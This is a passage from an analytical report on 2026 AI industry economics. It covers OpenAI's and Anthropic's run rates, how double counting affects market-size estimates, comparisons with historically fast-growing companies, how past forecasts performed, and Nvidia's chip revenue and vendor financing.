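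Dina collected journalists' conflicting accounts of where the higher number came from. The *Financial Times* traced it to OpenAI's investors, who had tried to produce a figure comparable with Anthropic's. Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated $70 billion to investors, but a source told CNN that the number did not come from the company. The Information attributed it to a single investor, who made the estimate after Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the run rate had grown 70% during the quarter. Mills reported on October 8 that the $70 billion was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method.

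OpenAI's recognised revenue helps test these accounts. The $10 billion it booked for the quarter fits a closing run rate of about $50 billion. If the run rate had instead risen steadily by 70% over the quarter to $70 billion, OpenAI would have booked about $13.6 billion, so $70 billion could be right only as a gross figure.

Even as a gross figure, it looks high. Partner sales would have had to add $20 billion to OpenAI's run rate, compared with at most $8 billion in April. That would be possible if sales through Azure had more than doubled in six months. But an arithmetic mistake could also have produced the number. Bloomberg and The Information had reported a run rate of just over $40 billion in mid-August, and 70% growth from $40 billion gives $68 billion. That calculation would be wrong, because the August figure already included half a quarter's growth and revenue from Azure sales that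 OpenAI no longer received. None of the accounts shows the investor's working, so this explanation is a guess.

On October 9, Bloomberg reported the $70 billion figure in a different sense, as the minimum run rate OpenAI expected to reach by the end of the year.

### One payment, three revenues

The choice between gross and net booking changes the revenue that one company reports. An analyst who adds up the revenues of several companies to measure the whole industry can also count the same dollar twice, because AI companies are often one another's customers.

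Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives an example from the research company Exponential View. A customer pays $100 for Cursor, an application that helps programmers write code. Cursor pays about $60 of this to a model developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and the developer pays about $30 to a cloud provider for computing.

| Company | Revenue | Paid to the next company | Kept |
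|---|---|---|---|
| Application | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Model developer | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Cloud provider | $30 | – | $30 |
| Total | $190 | $90 | $100 |

Each company's revenue is correct, but the total of $190 is nearly twice what the customer paid. An analyst can remove the overlap by counting only the customer's payment, or by adding up what each company keeps. Both methods give $100. National statisticians use the second method when they add up the value each business contributes to gross domestic product (GDP).

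Chip sales create another overlap. Part of the cloud provider's $30 pays for chips that it bought earlier. The chip maker booked the whole sale at the time, while the provider recovers the cost from customers over several years. Exponential View's total leaves out chip purchases because they are capital spending, as its founder, Azeem Azhar, explained in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*. Customers paid about $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to DeLong in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, while the chip designer Nvidia received $81.6 billion and its competitors about $15 billion. Including chip sales would bring the total to about $127 billion, more than four times what customers paid.

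Removing overlaps also matters when a company sells at a loss. Suppose an application company charges its customer $100 but pays the model developer $120, and its investors cover the difference. The developer's revenue is then $20 more than the final customer paid. A total based on final customers' payments counts only $100, so it doesn't treat the investors' $20 as demand for AI. Suppliers sometimes invest in their own customers, so part of that $20 may have come from the developer that receives it.

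### How large the market is

Exponential View built financial models of more than 1,000 companies and assigned each dollar to the company that kept it. In June 2026, it estimated that generative AI had brought in $110 billion over the previous twelve months, with a run rate of $175 billion. The twelve-month figure is 63% of the run rate, which is about what steady growth of nearly threefold a year would produce. Exponential View measured close to that growth for applications and models, so the estimate is internally consistent. Its inputs could still be wrong, because many of the companies are private and any model of their accounts involves guesses about what they earn and whom they pay.

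The division between layers is less certain than the total. DeLong reads the report as assigning $22.5 billion of the first quarter's $30 billion to data centre operators, $5 billion to model developers and $2.5 billion to applications (75%, 17% and 8%). Business Engineer puts the shares for the same quarter at 82%, 11% and 7%, a difference of about $1.7 billion for model developers alone. In both versions, most of what customers pay ends up with the companies that run the computers, even though the model developers report large revenues.

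*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) lists 68 suppliers of AI to businesses and grades the evidence for each one's sales. Only four disclosed AI revenue in regulatory filings, and all four sell chips or computing, mostly to companies that resell it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, received 67% of its revenue from Microsoft, which resold that capacity to its own customers. Four makers of servers and networking equipment reported annualised AI sales of about $77 billion, but only about $11 billion remained after Dubach excluded the chips inside the machines.

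Dubach estimated $63–73 billion as of May 2026, using only regulatory filings and dollar figures that executives gave on earnings calls. Adding weaker evidence, including the run rates of private companies, raised the central estimate to $123 billion. To avoid double counting, Dubach subtracted $11 billion for OpenAI models that Microsoft resold and an assumed $7 billion for Anthropic models that Amazon and Google resold.

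The $123 billion also relies on an outdated figure for Anthropic, which may matter as much as these overlaps. It includes $19 billion for Anthropic, although the company had announced a run rate of more than $30 billion in early April. Using the April figure would add $11 billion, more than the deduction for Anthropic's resold models.

Other published totals for 2025 differ fortyfold, mainly because they cover different things. Dubach compares surveys by the investment firm Menlo Ventures with estimates from the market researchers IDC and Gartner. Gartner counts the full price of any device with an AI feature, so a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200 to its total.

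| Estimate | Billions of dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | 37 | US businesses' spending on generative AI, 2025 |
| Dubach, strict | 63–73 | Business AI revenue with the strongest evidence, May 2026 |
| Exponential View | 110 | Generative AI revenue over twelve months, mid-2026 |
| Dubach, central | 123 | Business AI revenue including private run rates, May 2026 |
| Exponential View | 175 | Generative AI run rate, June 2026 |
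| IDC | 307 | AI hardware, software and services for businesses, 2025 |
| Gartner | 1,478 | All AI spending, including devices, 2025 |

Exponential View's $110 billion and Dubach's $123 billion don't confirm each other, though they are close. Dubach leaves out most consumer spending and includes older kinds of AI, such as software that predicts sales, while Exponential View counts only generative AI.

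Economists can also measure what the industry produces instead of what customers pay. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) treat AI as a single sector of the US economy and put its GDP at about $250 billion in 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI. GDP normally includes investment such as new data centres, so it can be much larger than sales to final customers. Korinek and McKelvey also estimate growth of about 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. The adjustment counts model improvements as extra output, so this rate cannot be compared with revenue growth.

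## AI revenue growth and the fastest-growing companies of the past

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that only seven American companies in the previous fifty years had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales within ten years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*. Tesla and Meta were the fastest at seven years each, and Google took ten. OpenAI was then forecasting that its sales would rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion by 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI called this unprecedented because OpenAI would make the jump in about three years.

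A related Epoch AI chart also includes Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, according to the website Aigazine. The table uses sales figures from the annual reports of five of these companies, without adjusting for inflation.

| Company | Passed $10 billion | Passed $100 billion | Years | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (fiscal years) | 2019 | 2025 | 6 | 49% |
| Apple (after falling back in the 1990s) | 2005 | 2011 | 6 | 41% |
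| Meta | 2014 | 2021 | 7 | 38% |
| Amazon | 2006 | 2015 | 9 | 29% |
| Google | 2006 | 2017 | 11 | 24% |

These counts differ a little from Epoch AI's, probably because Epoch AI adjusted for inflation. Tesla had never sold more than $97.7 billion in a year, so it reaches $100 billion only if its sales are converted into later prices. Using 2025 prices also shortens Google's climb to ten years. The conclusion is the same with either method. OpenAI's sales would have to grow 97% a year to reach $100 billion in 2028, or 67% a year to reach it in 2029, while none of the five companies averaged even 50%.

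The search covered only American companies, and a foreign one may have been faster. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, grew from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue in six years, compared with 14 for Google and 28 for Microsoft. If so, ByteDance went from $10 billion to $100 billion in less than six years, and OpenAI's forecast would be faster only if that step took ByteDance more than about three. The estimate is uncertain because ByteDance is private and not all of FutureSearch's dates are reliable. For example, it starts Amazon's count in 1997, when Amazon's sales were only $148 million.

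### Combined growth in 2026

The August 2026 update by You and Bye adds OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates together, because Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic's growth alone might exaggerate the market's growth. The combined run rate grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025. The update's factor of 7.5 for 2026 assumes that the pace from January to August would last all year.

It did not last. The table adds run rates for the end of October to the series, with Anthropic at $81 billion and OpenAI at $50 billion. OpenAI's run rate was about the same in September and November.

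| Date | Combined run rate, billions of dollars | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2.1 | – |
| Start of 2025 | 6.5 | 7 months |
| Start of 2026 | 30 | 5 months |
| End of March 2026 | 55 | 3–4 months |
| August 2026 | 105 | 4–5 months |
| End of October 2026 | 131 | 8–9 months |

You and Bye noticed the first signs of this slowdown but warned against drawing strong conclusions from them, because the dates and amounts in such reports are imprecise. The slowdown is much clearer in the autumn figures. A multiple of 7.5 would require a combined run rate of $225 billion at the end of December. If OpenAI stays at $50 billion and Anthropic grows 5–14% a month, the combined run rate will be $139–155 billion at the end of the year, a multiple of 4.6 to 5.2.

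On that projection, the two companies' sales would grow by roughly the same percentage in 2026 as in 2025. That is remarkable because percentage growth normally falls as companies get larger, and these two started 2026 with nearly five times the sales they had a year earlier.

The combined series also doesn't show that OpenAI's growth slowed. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's run rate grew 13.8-fold per year between March and December 2023, and 3.2-fold per year from then until August 2025. Most of the combined acceleration in 2025 therefore came from Anthropic.

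### How fair is the comparison?

The older companies' figures are annual sales, while the AI figures are run rates. Run rates make a growing company look larger on a given day but do little to exaggerate how fast it grew. A growing company's run rate passes any milestone before its annual revenue does. Under steady growth, the delay is about five and a half months for a company that triples its sales each year and just under five months for one that grows twelvefold. Because these delays are similar, using run rates moves both milestones by a similar amount and barely changes the time between them.

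Anthropic's accounts support this. Its run rate passed $10 billion early in 2026, and its revenue over the previous twelve months passed that mark in April. If its sales grow 5% a month from October's level, its twelve-month revenue will pass $100 billion around September 2027, less than a year and a half after it passed $10 billion. If sales stay at October's level, twelve-month revenue will remain below $100 billion.

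Inflation matters less, because its effects are small compared with sales that triple in a year. American consumer prices rose about 60% between 2006 and 2025, so Google's $10.6 billion of sales in 2006 would be about $17 billion in 2025 prices. An AI company with $10 billion in sales today is smaller in real terms than Google was when its sales reached that figure, which makes fast growth somewhat easier. But part of Google's growth in the eleven years after 2006 was due to inflation.

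Excluding growth from acquisitions would weaken the older companies' records more than the AI companies'. A merger can immediately double a company's sales, so Axios left such cases out when it looked for precedents for Anthropic. Other purchases are harder to spot in the accounts. The drug company Gilead bought Pharmasset for about $11 billion before Pharmasset had any product on the market. The hepatitis C drug Gilead acquired then brought in billions, and those sales look like Gilead's own growth.

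The choice of starting revenue can change which companies rank as the fastest-growing. Moderna's revenue rose 23-fold in one year, from $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021, when governments bought its COVID-19 vaccine. That is about twice Anthropic's multiple for 2025, and Moderna started from a larger base. By 2024 its revenue had fallen to $3.2 billion. A list of companies that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion leaves Moderna out, although its experience may be as relevant to AI as Meta's. The Decoder mentions Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere as companies that reached $10 billion quickly but have not yet passed $40 billion.

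When the fastest-growing companies are picked after the fact, part of their exceptional growth is luck. If growth rates followed a bell curve, Mauboussin and Callahan's base rates for companies with $8–12 billion in sales imply that the fastest of 1,000 such companies would grow about 37% a year over five years, close to Meta's 38%. Real growth rates have more extreme values than a bell curve, but picking companies after the fact still can't easily explain OpenAI's growth. Its revenue is on course to rise from $13 billion in 2025 to about $35 billion in 2026.

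Selection is a bigger problem for statements about "AI companies" in general, because the record belongs to two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, though they make up most of the market. Every other specialist model developer had a run rate below $1 billion when last measured in late 2025 or 2026, according to You and Bye. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

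Adding Anthropic's and OpenAI's run rates together removes the effect of customers who switch between them. In October 2026, Anthropic's run rate rose 14% while OpenAI's was roughly flat, so the combined figure rose about 8%. The combined figure still includes sales that either company takes from Google or from makers of conventional software, although those sales are not new to the economy.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly from Google in how much money investors gave them. The two had raised $242.6 billion by April 2026, according to Forbes figures reported by Coinlive (2026). Their combined run rate was then about $55 billion, or 23 cents of annualised sales for each dollar raised. PitchBook (2026) gives a ratio of 0.16 for Databricks, a fast-growing data-software company. Google had raised little more than $25 million before it went public, and its 2003 sales were over $50 for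 each dollar raised.

The ratio of sales to funding has improved since April. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's total funding at $130 billion, or 62 cents of annualised sales per dollar raised at the end of October. Funding totals are uncertain because companies announce investments that may never happen. Epoch AI's database lists Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI as probably cancelled or on hold. Much of the money is also for future growth, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. But unlike Google's early growth, the AI companies' growth is not yet evidence that customers will pay for the whole business.

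### What became of four fast growers

The companies in the table below all grew very fast, and their annual reports show four different outcomes. Zoom's financial year ends in January, so its "2021" figures mostly cover calendar year 2020.

| Company | A year of rapid growth | Rise in sales that year, billions of dollars | Later sales, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2003 | 0.4 to 1.5 | 10.6 (2006), 111 (2017), over 400 (2025) |
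| Gilead | 2014 | 11.2 to 24.9 | 32.6 (2015), 22.1 (2018) |
| Zoom | 2021 | 0.6 to 2.7 | 4.1 (2022), 4.7 (2025) |
| Groupon | 2011 | 0.3 to 1.6 | 3.2 (2014), 0.5 (2025) |

Google sold advertising beside search results and charged advertisers only when someone clicked. People kept searching, and advertisers kept buying ads because they could see what their money bought. Google made an operating profit of $342 million in 2003, before most of its growth.

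Gilead's hepatitis C drugs cured most patients in about twelve weeks, so each successful treatment removed a customer. Patients who had been waiting for a cure were treated first. Although the drugs were extremely valuable to the people who took them, sales fell from $19.1 billion in 2015 to $3.7 billion by 2018, as fewer patients started treatment and competitors pushed prices down.

Zoom's video calls replaced in-person meetings during the pandemic. When offices reopened, the company kept most of its customers and its sales held near their new level, but growth almost stopped. Sales rose only about 3% in its 2025 financial year. The pandemic had brought forward several years of adoption, and investors who expected the fast growth to continue were wrong.

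Groupon struggled because many of its merchants lost money on the discounts and had little reason to offer them again. Part of the later fall in its revenue was an accounting effect, because it stopped selling most goods itself and began to record only a commission. But it was also losing customers and merchants.

Growth rates alone would not have shown which companies were headed for trouble. In the year each company first passed $1 billion in sales, Groupon's sales rose fivefold and Google's a little over threefold. Telling the companies apart required knowing how many patients were left to treat, why people were making video calls, or whether merchants made money.

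AI companies could resemble more than one of these earlier companies, because some customers have a one-time need and others a recurring one. A business that uses a coding agent to rewrite an old billing system needs the rewrite only once, like a patient who needs one course of treatment, while a business that uses the same agent to write new software every week is more like an advertiser who keeps buying ads from Google. Total token fees don't show how much revenue comes from each kind of use.

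### How forecasts from the trend have performed

In early 2026, Epoch AI used past growth to estimate when Anthropic's run rate would overtake OpenAI's. It fitted an exponential curve to each company's run rate after the company first reached $1 billion. OpenAI's run rate had been growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. The curves crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval for the date of February 2026 to April 2027. The interval reflected only the scatter in the data, and Epoch AI's newsletter called extrapolation "an aggressive way to forecast revenues".

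Anthropic's revenue run rate probably overtook OpenAI's in April. It had risen from $19 billion to more than $30 billion in about a month, while OpenAI's had been just over $25 billion at the end of February. Muppidi, a reporter at The Information, thought Anthropic was probably ahead even after allowing for the companies' different accounting. Peers, in *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, also concluded that Anthropic was ahead, but complained that run rates were not what investors needed to know. On the most generous estimate of OpenAI's gross sales, Anthropic moved ahead slightly later. By late May, when Anthropic announced a run rate of $47 billion, it was almost certainly ahead however revenue was counted.

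The forecast was therefore right about the direction, and its date was three or four months too late. The actual date fell inside the forecast's interval, but that was an easy test because the interval spanned fourteen months. Revenue levels are a harder test. Epoch AI's curves put both companies at about $43 billion in August. OpenAI was close to that, at just over $40 billion, but Anthropic was at about $65 billion, some 50% above the forecast.

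Epoch AI also tested whether Anthropic's growth had recently slowed. A model in which the growth rate changed in July 2025 fit the data better, by a likelihood ratio of seven to one, and showed the run rate growing 7x per year after that. Extending this slower trend moved the projected crossing to December 2026, which proved less accurate than the original projection, so even a real slowdown over a few months was a poor guide to later growth.

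The companies' own plans did no better overall. In mid-December 2025, Anthropic projected a run rate of $32 billion by the end of 2026, according to Muppidi, but it passed that level by May. OpenAI's more cautious budget came closer than Epoch AI's trend. The budget reportedly assumed growth of about 2.2 times in 2026, which would take OpenAI's run rate from about $21 billion to $46 billion, while the trend implied about $71 billion. With one month left in the year, OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion.

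Critics of longer forecasts have so far been too pessimistic. In April 2025, Battelle Media (2025) dismissed as "fantasy" a leaked OpenAI projection of $129 billion in revenue for 2029, because sales would have to double every year for five years from less than $4 billion in 2024. It noted that even Google had only about $1.5 billion in revenue in the year before it went public. Doubling every year would require about $15 billion in 2026, and OpenAI is on course for more than twice that. To reach $129 billion by 2029, it would now have to grow about 54% a year, which is still faster than any company in the first table averaged.

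The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had "optimistically" projected combined revenue of $85 billion by 2027. If both hold their latest pace through December, they will book about $88 billion in 2026, exceeding that projection a year early.

Newer forecasts are higher. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted in late 2025 at revenue of $100 billion by 2027 (Fortune, 2025). Sales would have to almost triple next year to reach that, which looks unlikely after a flat autumn. In February 2026 the company was projecting more than $280 billion for 2030 (Fortune, 2026), or growth of about 68% a year from this year's likely total. Muppidi and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*, reported that OpenAI had raised its five-year revenue outlook by about 27% but also expected to use far more cash.

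### Six years to the size of the world economy

The six-year calculation by You and Bye starts from the two companies' combined run rate of about $100 billion in August, a little under one-thousandth of the world economy. Revenue that triples every year grows about tenfold every two years, and a thousandfold in about six. At that rate, the companies' combined revenue would reach $0.9 trillion after two years, $8 trillion after four and $73 trillion after six.

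You and Bye call this calculation very naive. Revenue includes payments to suppliers, so it differs from economic output, and they don't address exactly how the two relate. They also expect the usual slowdown in growth as the easiest technical improvements run out and most potential customers sign up. They use the calculation to estimate the latest date by which growth would have to slow, and they treat each further year of tripling as a step towards AI reshaping the whole economy.

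*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* applies similar reasoning to staff numbers, projecting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together would employ about two-thirds as many people by 2033 as today's American technology industry. The essay considers this large but possible. By July 2047, the same trends would give OpenAI 32 billion employees and Anthropic 600 billion, many times the number of people alive. The curve doesn't show when between those dates the projection stops being credible. Judging that requires knowing what limits hiring or, for revenue, what customers can afford and what AI can do for them.

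You and Bye make a more modest prediction that is easier to test. If model performance keeps improving and combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027, they expect AI to eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if progress then stops, because existing models would keep spreading to new customers. This assumes that prices hold up. If the best models stopped improving, competitors would have time to catch up and undercut their prices, and AI use could spread widely without increasing sellers' revenue.

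### Coding agents or a pattern that repeats

The surge that You and Bye link to coding agents followed the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If the surge was a single event, growth should slow as programmers finish adopting the new tools. If each substantial gain in capability opens a new market, coding is the first of several, and the next could be for agents that manage large projects or do office work outside programming.

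Both readings predict rapid growth in early 2026 and some slowing afterwards, so the total alone can't decide between them. More detailed figures could:

- Revenue by type of work. A single jump would leave most growth in coding, whereas a repeating pattern would show other kinds of work starting to climb.
- Spending by customers who adopted coding agents early. If it levels off after a year, the market is filling up. If it rises again when better models arrive, capability is creating new demand.
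- Growth after a strong new model compared with growth between releases, once analysts have allowed for price changes and for customers who switch from a rival.

The evidence since August is mixed. The longer doubling time fits a single jump, but Anthropic's 14% growth in October fits less well because it followed about a month of much slower growth. OpenAI's flat autumn is weak evidence of how a large gain in capability would affect growth, since customers reportedly received GPT-6.2 poorly.

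Anthropic's customer numbers don't show what drove its growth either. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, according to Ehsan. This 12.5-fold increase nearly matched the growth in the company's revenue. Thousands of new businesses may have signed up, as in an ordinary diffusion curve, but it's equally possible that thousands of small customers found more uses for the models and raised their spending to $100,000 or more.

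A shortage of computing capacity could also slow sales while demand is still rising. Nolan reported that Anthropic bought capacity on short-term contracts in the third quarter, even though it cost significantly more than capacity under its long-term deals. A company does that when its customers want more than its existing capacity can supply. If the shortage held sales back, growth should pick up again when new data centres open, but if growth stays slow, weaker demand becomes the better explanation.

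### Revenue as a measure of automated research

Some forecasters use AI revenue to estimate how close AI is to automating its own development. You and Bye note that the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has proposed a model that relates revenue to the automation of coding and AI research. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one of the milestones it tracks, the "Automated Coder", as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland made a similar change.

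Forecasters can use revenue as a rough measure of AI's real-world capability, which benchmark scores may misrepresent, assuming that customers pay more for AI that can do more. They estimate how much revenue AI would earn at a capability milestone, then calculate how long it would take to reach that level at current growth rates. If an Automated Coder would earn its makers $1 trillion a year, an invented figure, revenue would have to grow 7.6-fold from a combined run rate of $131 billion. That would take about 22 months if revenue triples every year and about 35 months if it doubles. If the true figure is $3 trillion, it would take a year longer at the tripling rate.

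A threefold error in the target shifts the estimate by only a year. The estimate is more sensitive to the growth rate, which has changed a great deal within 2026. It also treats all revenue growth as a sign of better AI, although some of it comes from more customers buying existing AI. The distinction You and Bye draw between progress and diffusion matters even more here than in a sales forecast, because diffusion can continue for years after capability stops improving.

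Revenue can also miss progress, because AI companies don't pay themselves for the models their own staff use. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow eightfold in a quarter, whereas OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter. Internal use is closer to what the AI Futures Project wants to measure, but it lacks revenue's main advantage, which is that customers who pay for tokens have presumably decided they are worth the price. A researcher with a generous allowance may use tokens on work that nobody would buy.

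## Chip sales, investment in customers and the telecom boom

In the three months to October 25, 2026, the chip designer Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined had earned in their entire history. About 93% of it came from sales to data centres, mostly of processors (GPUs) and networking equipment for training and running AI models. This is recognised revenue, so it avoids the problems of a run rate. But many of the buyers are preparing to supply AI to others, and Nvidia has helped some of them pay for their purchases.

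### Nvidia's growth

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so the first row of the table mostly covers 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected sales. Most of the annual figures come from Fortune (2026), and the rest from Nvidia's annual reports and quarterly results. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Financial year | Revenue | Growth | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2023 | 27.0 | 0% | 4.4 |
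| To January 2024 | 60.9 | 126% | 29.8 |
| To January 2025 | 130.5 | 114% | 72.9 |
| To January 2026 | 215.9 | 65% | 120.1 |
| First nine months of the year to January 2027 | 293.6 | 99% | 183.3 |

Nvidia's revenue was $5.9 billion in the quarter ending October 2022 and nearly 20 times as large four years later, which gives a doubling time of about 11 months. Year-on-year growth rose from 62% in the quarter ending October 2025 to 106% in the quarter ending July 2026, then slipped to 103%.

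Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is 12% more than in the previous quarter, but the new quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so weekly sales would rise only about 4%. Nvidia usually exceeds its forecasts, so the forecast is weak evidence of a slowdown.

Nvidia is also very profitable, keeping 67 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit in the latest quarter. Its net income includes gains on shares it owns in other companies. Nvidia (2026) reported in its August quarterly filing that these gains came to $23.7 billion in the six months to July 2026, a sixth of its pre-tax profit. Some of the shares are in AI developers, so a fall in enthusiasm for AI would probably reduce these gains and chip sales at the same time.

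Nvidia sells far more than any other designer of AI chips. Broadcom, which helps Google and others design their own chips, sold about $20 billion of AI products in its 2025 financial year, and AMD's data centre sales were $16.6 billion in 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for all three, had revenue of about $122 billion that year, about 60% more than in 2022. Nvidia's annual revenue rose eightfold over roughly the same period.

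Nvidia depends on a few large buyers. Three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the six months to July, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Together they paid about $78 billion. A direct customer may be a server manufacturer that builds the chips into machines for someone else, so these shares don't show who ends up using the chips.

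In its latest quarter, Nvidia earned $60.1 billion of its data centre revenue from the largest cloud and internet companies. The other $47.5 billion came from other buyers, including businesses in other industries and smaller AI clouds, which rent out computing. Sales to these other buyers nearly tripled in a year and accounted for more than half of the growth in data centre revenue. Many of the AI clouds are young companies that rely on borrowed money, so Nvidia's growth has come to depend more on what lenders will finance.

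### What a chip order measures

A business usually buys tokens for work it is doing that day, but a cloud company that orders GPUs has to wait for delivery, house and power them, and recover the cost over several years. It bases its order on how much computing it expects to use or sell during those years. It may also order more than it needs because it fears shortages.

Nvidia makes similar bets when it orders from its own suppliers. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. It cost Nvidia about $29 billion to make the products it sold in the latest quarter, so the commitments would cover more than three years of production at that pace. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of them, but their size shows that it is preparing for much higher sales, which isn't evidence that the final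 customers will appear.

Equipment orders also swing more sharply than the sales they support. The American economist John Maurice Clark described this effect, the accelerator, in 1917, using orders for railway cars. It follows from a short formula:

orders = v × (increase in yearly sales) + d × (existing equipment)

Here v is the dollars of equipment needed for each dollar of yearly sales, and d is the share of existing equipment that needs replacing each year. Suppose v is 3 and equipment lasts five years, so d is one fifth. A hypothetical AI industry starts with yearly sales of $10 billion and equipment worth $30 billion. The table is in billions of dollars.

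| Year | AI sales | Orders for expansion | Orders for replacement | Total orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 24 | 84 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 36 | 96 |
| 5 | 80 | 0 | 48 | 48 |

From year 2 to year 4, sales rise by a constant $20 billion a year, so orders for expansion stay flat at $60 billion. Total orders keep rising only because there is more equipment to replace. In year 5, AI sales stay at their record level, but equipment orders fall by half. If the equipment lasted 20 years, replacement orders in year 5 would be only $12 billion, and total orders would drop by 83%.

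OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate grew by roughly $8 billion a month in the first quarter of 2026 and by a nearly constant $10–11 billion a month from then until October. Under the accelerator formula, orders for expansion should therefore have been roughly flat since the spring, but Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose 42% between April and October.

There are several possible reasons. Google and Meta use AI chips in their own products, developers need them to train new models, and some buyers may still be making up for earlier shortages. Buyers may also expect AI sales to start rising by larger amounts. If that is the main reason and sales only keep rising by the same amounts, buyers would be disappointed and order less. More efficient chips could also reduce orders, because buyers would need less equipment per dollar of sales.

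### Nvidia, OpenAI and money that returns

In vendor financing, a supplier lends to or invests in a customer, which then buys the supplier's products. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI built 10 gigawatts of data centres with Nvidia's systems. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had estimated that each gigawatt brought the company about $35 billion in sales. At that rate, the full plan would have produced about $350 billion in sales, and Nvidia's investment could have paid for at most about 29% of them. The rest would have had to come from OpenAI's customers, other investors and lenders.

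That investment probably won't happen as planned, but in August 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations connected with PORTS-Pike, a data centre campus for OpenAI in Ohio. In exchange, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

The guarantee makes lending to the project safer, because Nvidia may have to pay if its partners default. Nvidia records sales as the campus fills with equipment, while OpenAI has to earn enough from customers, or raise enough from investors, to keep up its payments for the site. The guarantee costs Nvidia nothing unless OpenAI falls short, in which case Nvidia may have to cover part of the cost of a campus built to hold its own products, years after it booked the revenue.

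Nvidia's guarantees for all partners totalled up to $118 billion in October, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reported that the company had paid nothing under them by October 25 and that the support takes effect gradually as projects are built. The $118 billion is therefore the most Nvidia could lose on these guarantees in the future.

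### How much of the demand is circular?

Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer also collects $6 billion from its customers and spends all $16 billion on the supplier's chips. The supplier reports $16 billion of revenue, but only $6 billion of it came from customers paying to use AI.

At a gross margin of 75%, close to Nvidia's, the chips the developer buys with the supplier's $10 billion cost $2.5 billion to make. The supplier has in effect exchanged those chips for shares in the developer. If the developer succeeds, the shares may be worth more than $10 billion. If it fails, the supplier writes off the shares, which cancels the $7.5 billion profit it reported on the chips and leaves it with a $2.5 billion loss.

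Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much of its revenue could come from its own investments. In the six months to July 2026, it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, equal to 24% of its revenue, up from $1.2 billion, or about 1%, in the same months of 2025. Some of the recipients probably buy few chips, and AI developers also spend investors' money on staff and electricity, so the amount that came straight back as chip purchases was probably less than 24% of revenue. But investment often lets a developer borrow more, and Nvidia's guarantees support borrowing that isn't part of the $42.4 billion.

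Most of Nvidia's revenue therefore probably didn't come from its own money, but this is harder to establish for its revenue growth. Its revenue in those six months was $87 billion higher than a year earlier, and its spending on shares was $41 billion higher. If all of that extra spending had returned as orders, it would account for nearly half of the revenue increase.

Nvidia also gives some large, creditworthy customers 90 days to a year to pay, though payment is generally due shortly after delivery. Customers' unpaid bills rose from $38.5 billion in January to $63.1 billion in July, or from about 51 days of sales to about 60. The increase in days is modest, and a few large orders late in the quarter could have caused it.

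Even when the money spent on chips comes from outside Nvidia, it may not come from AI customers. A cloud company may buy chips with profits from online shopping or advertising, and an AI developer may rent them with money from venture capitalists. Nvidia didn't supply those funds, so they aren't circular, but they still reflect expectations about AI sales. OpenAI and Anthropic booked a combined $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 25% of Nvidia's data centre revenue for a period of the same length. Other companies sell AI too, and the equipment will last for years, but the gap shows how much of the spending depends on future customers.

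### The case for the deals

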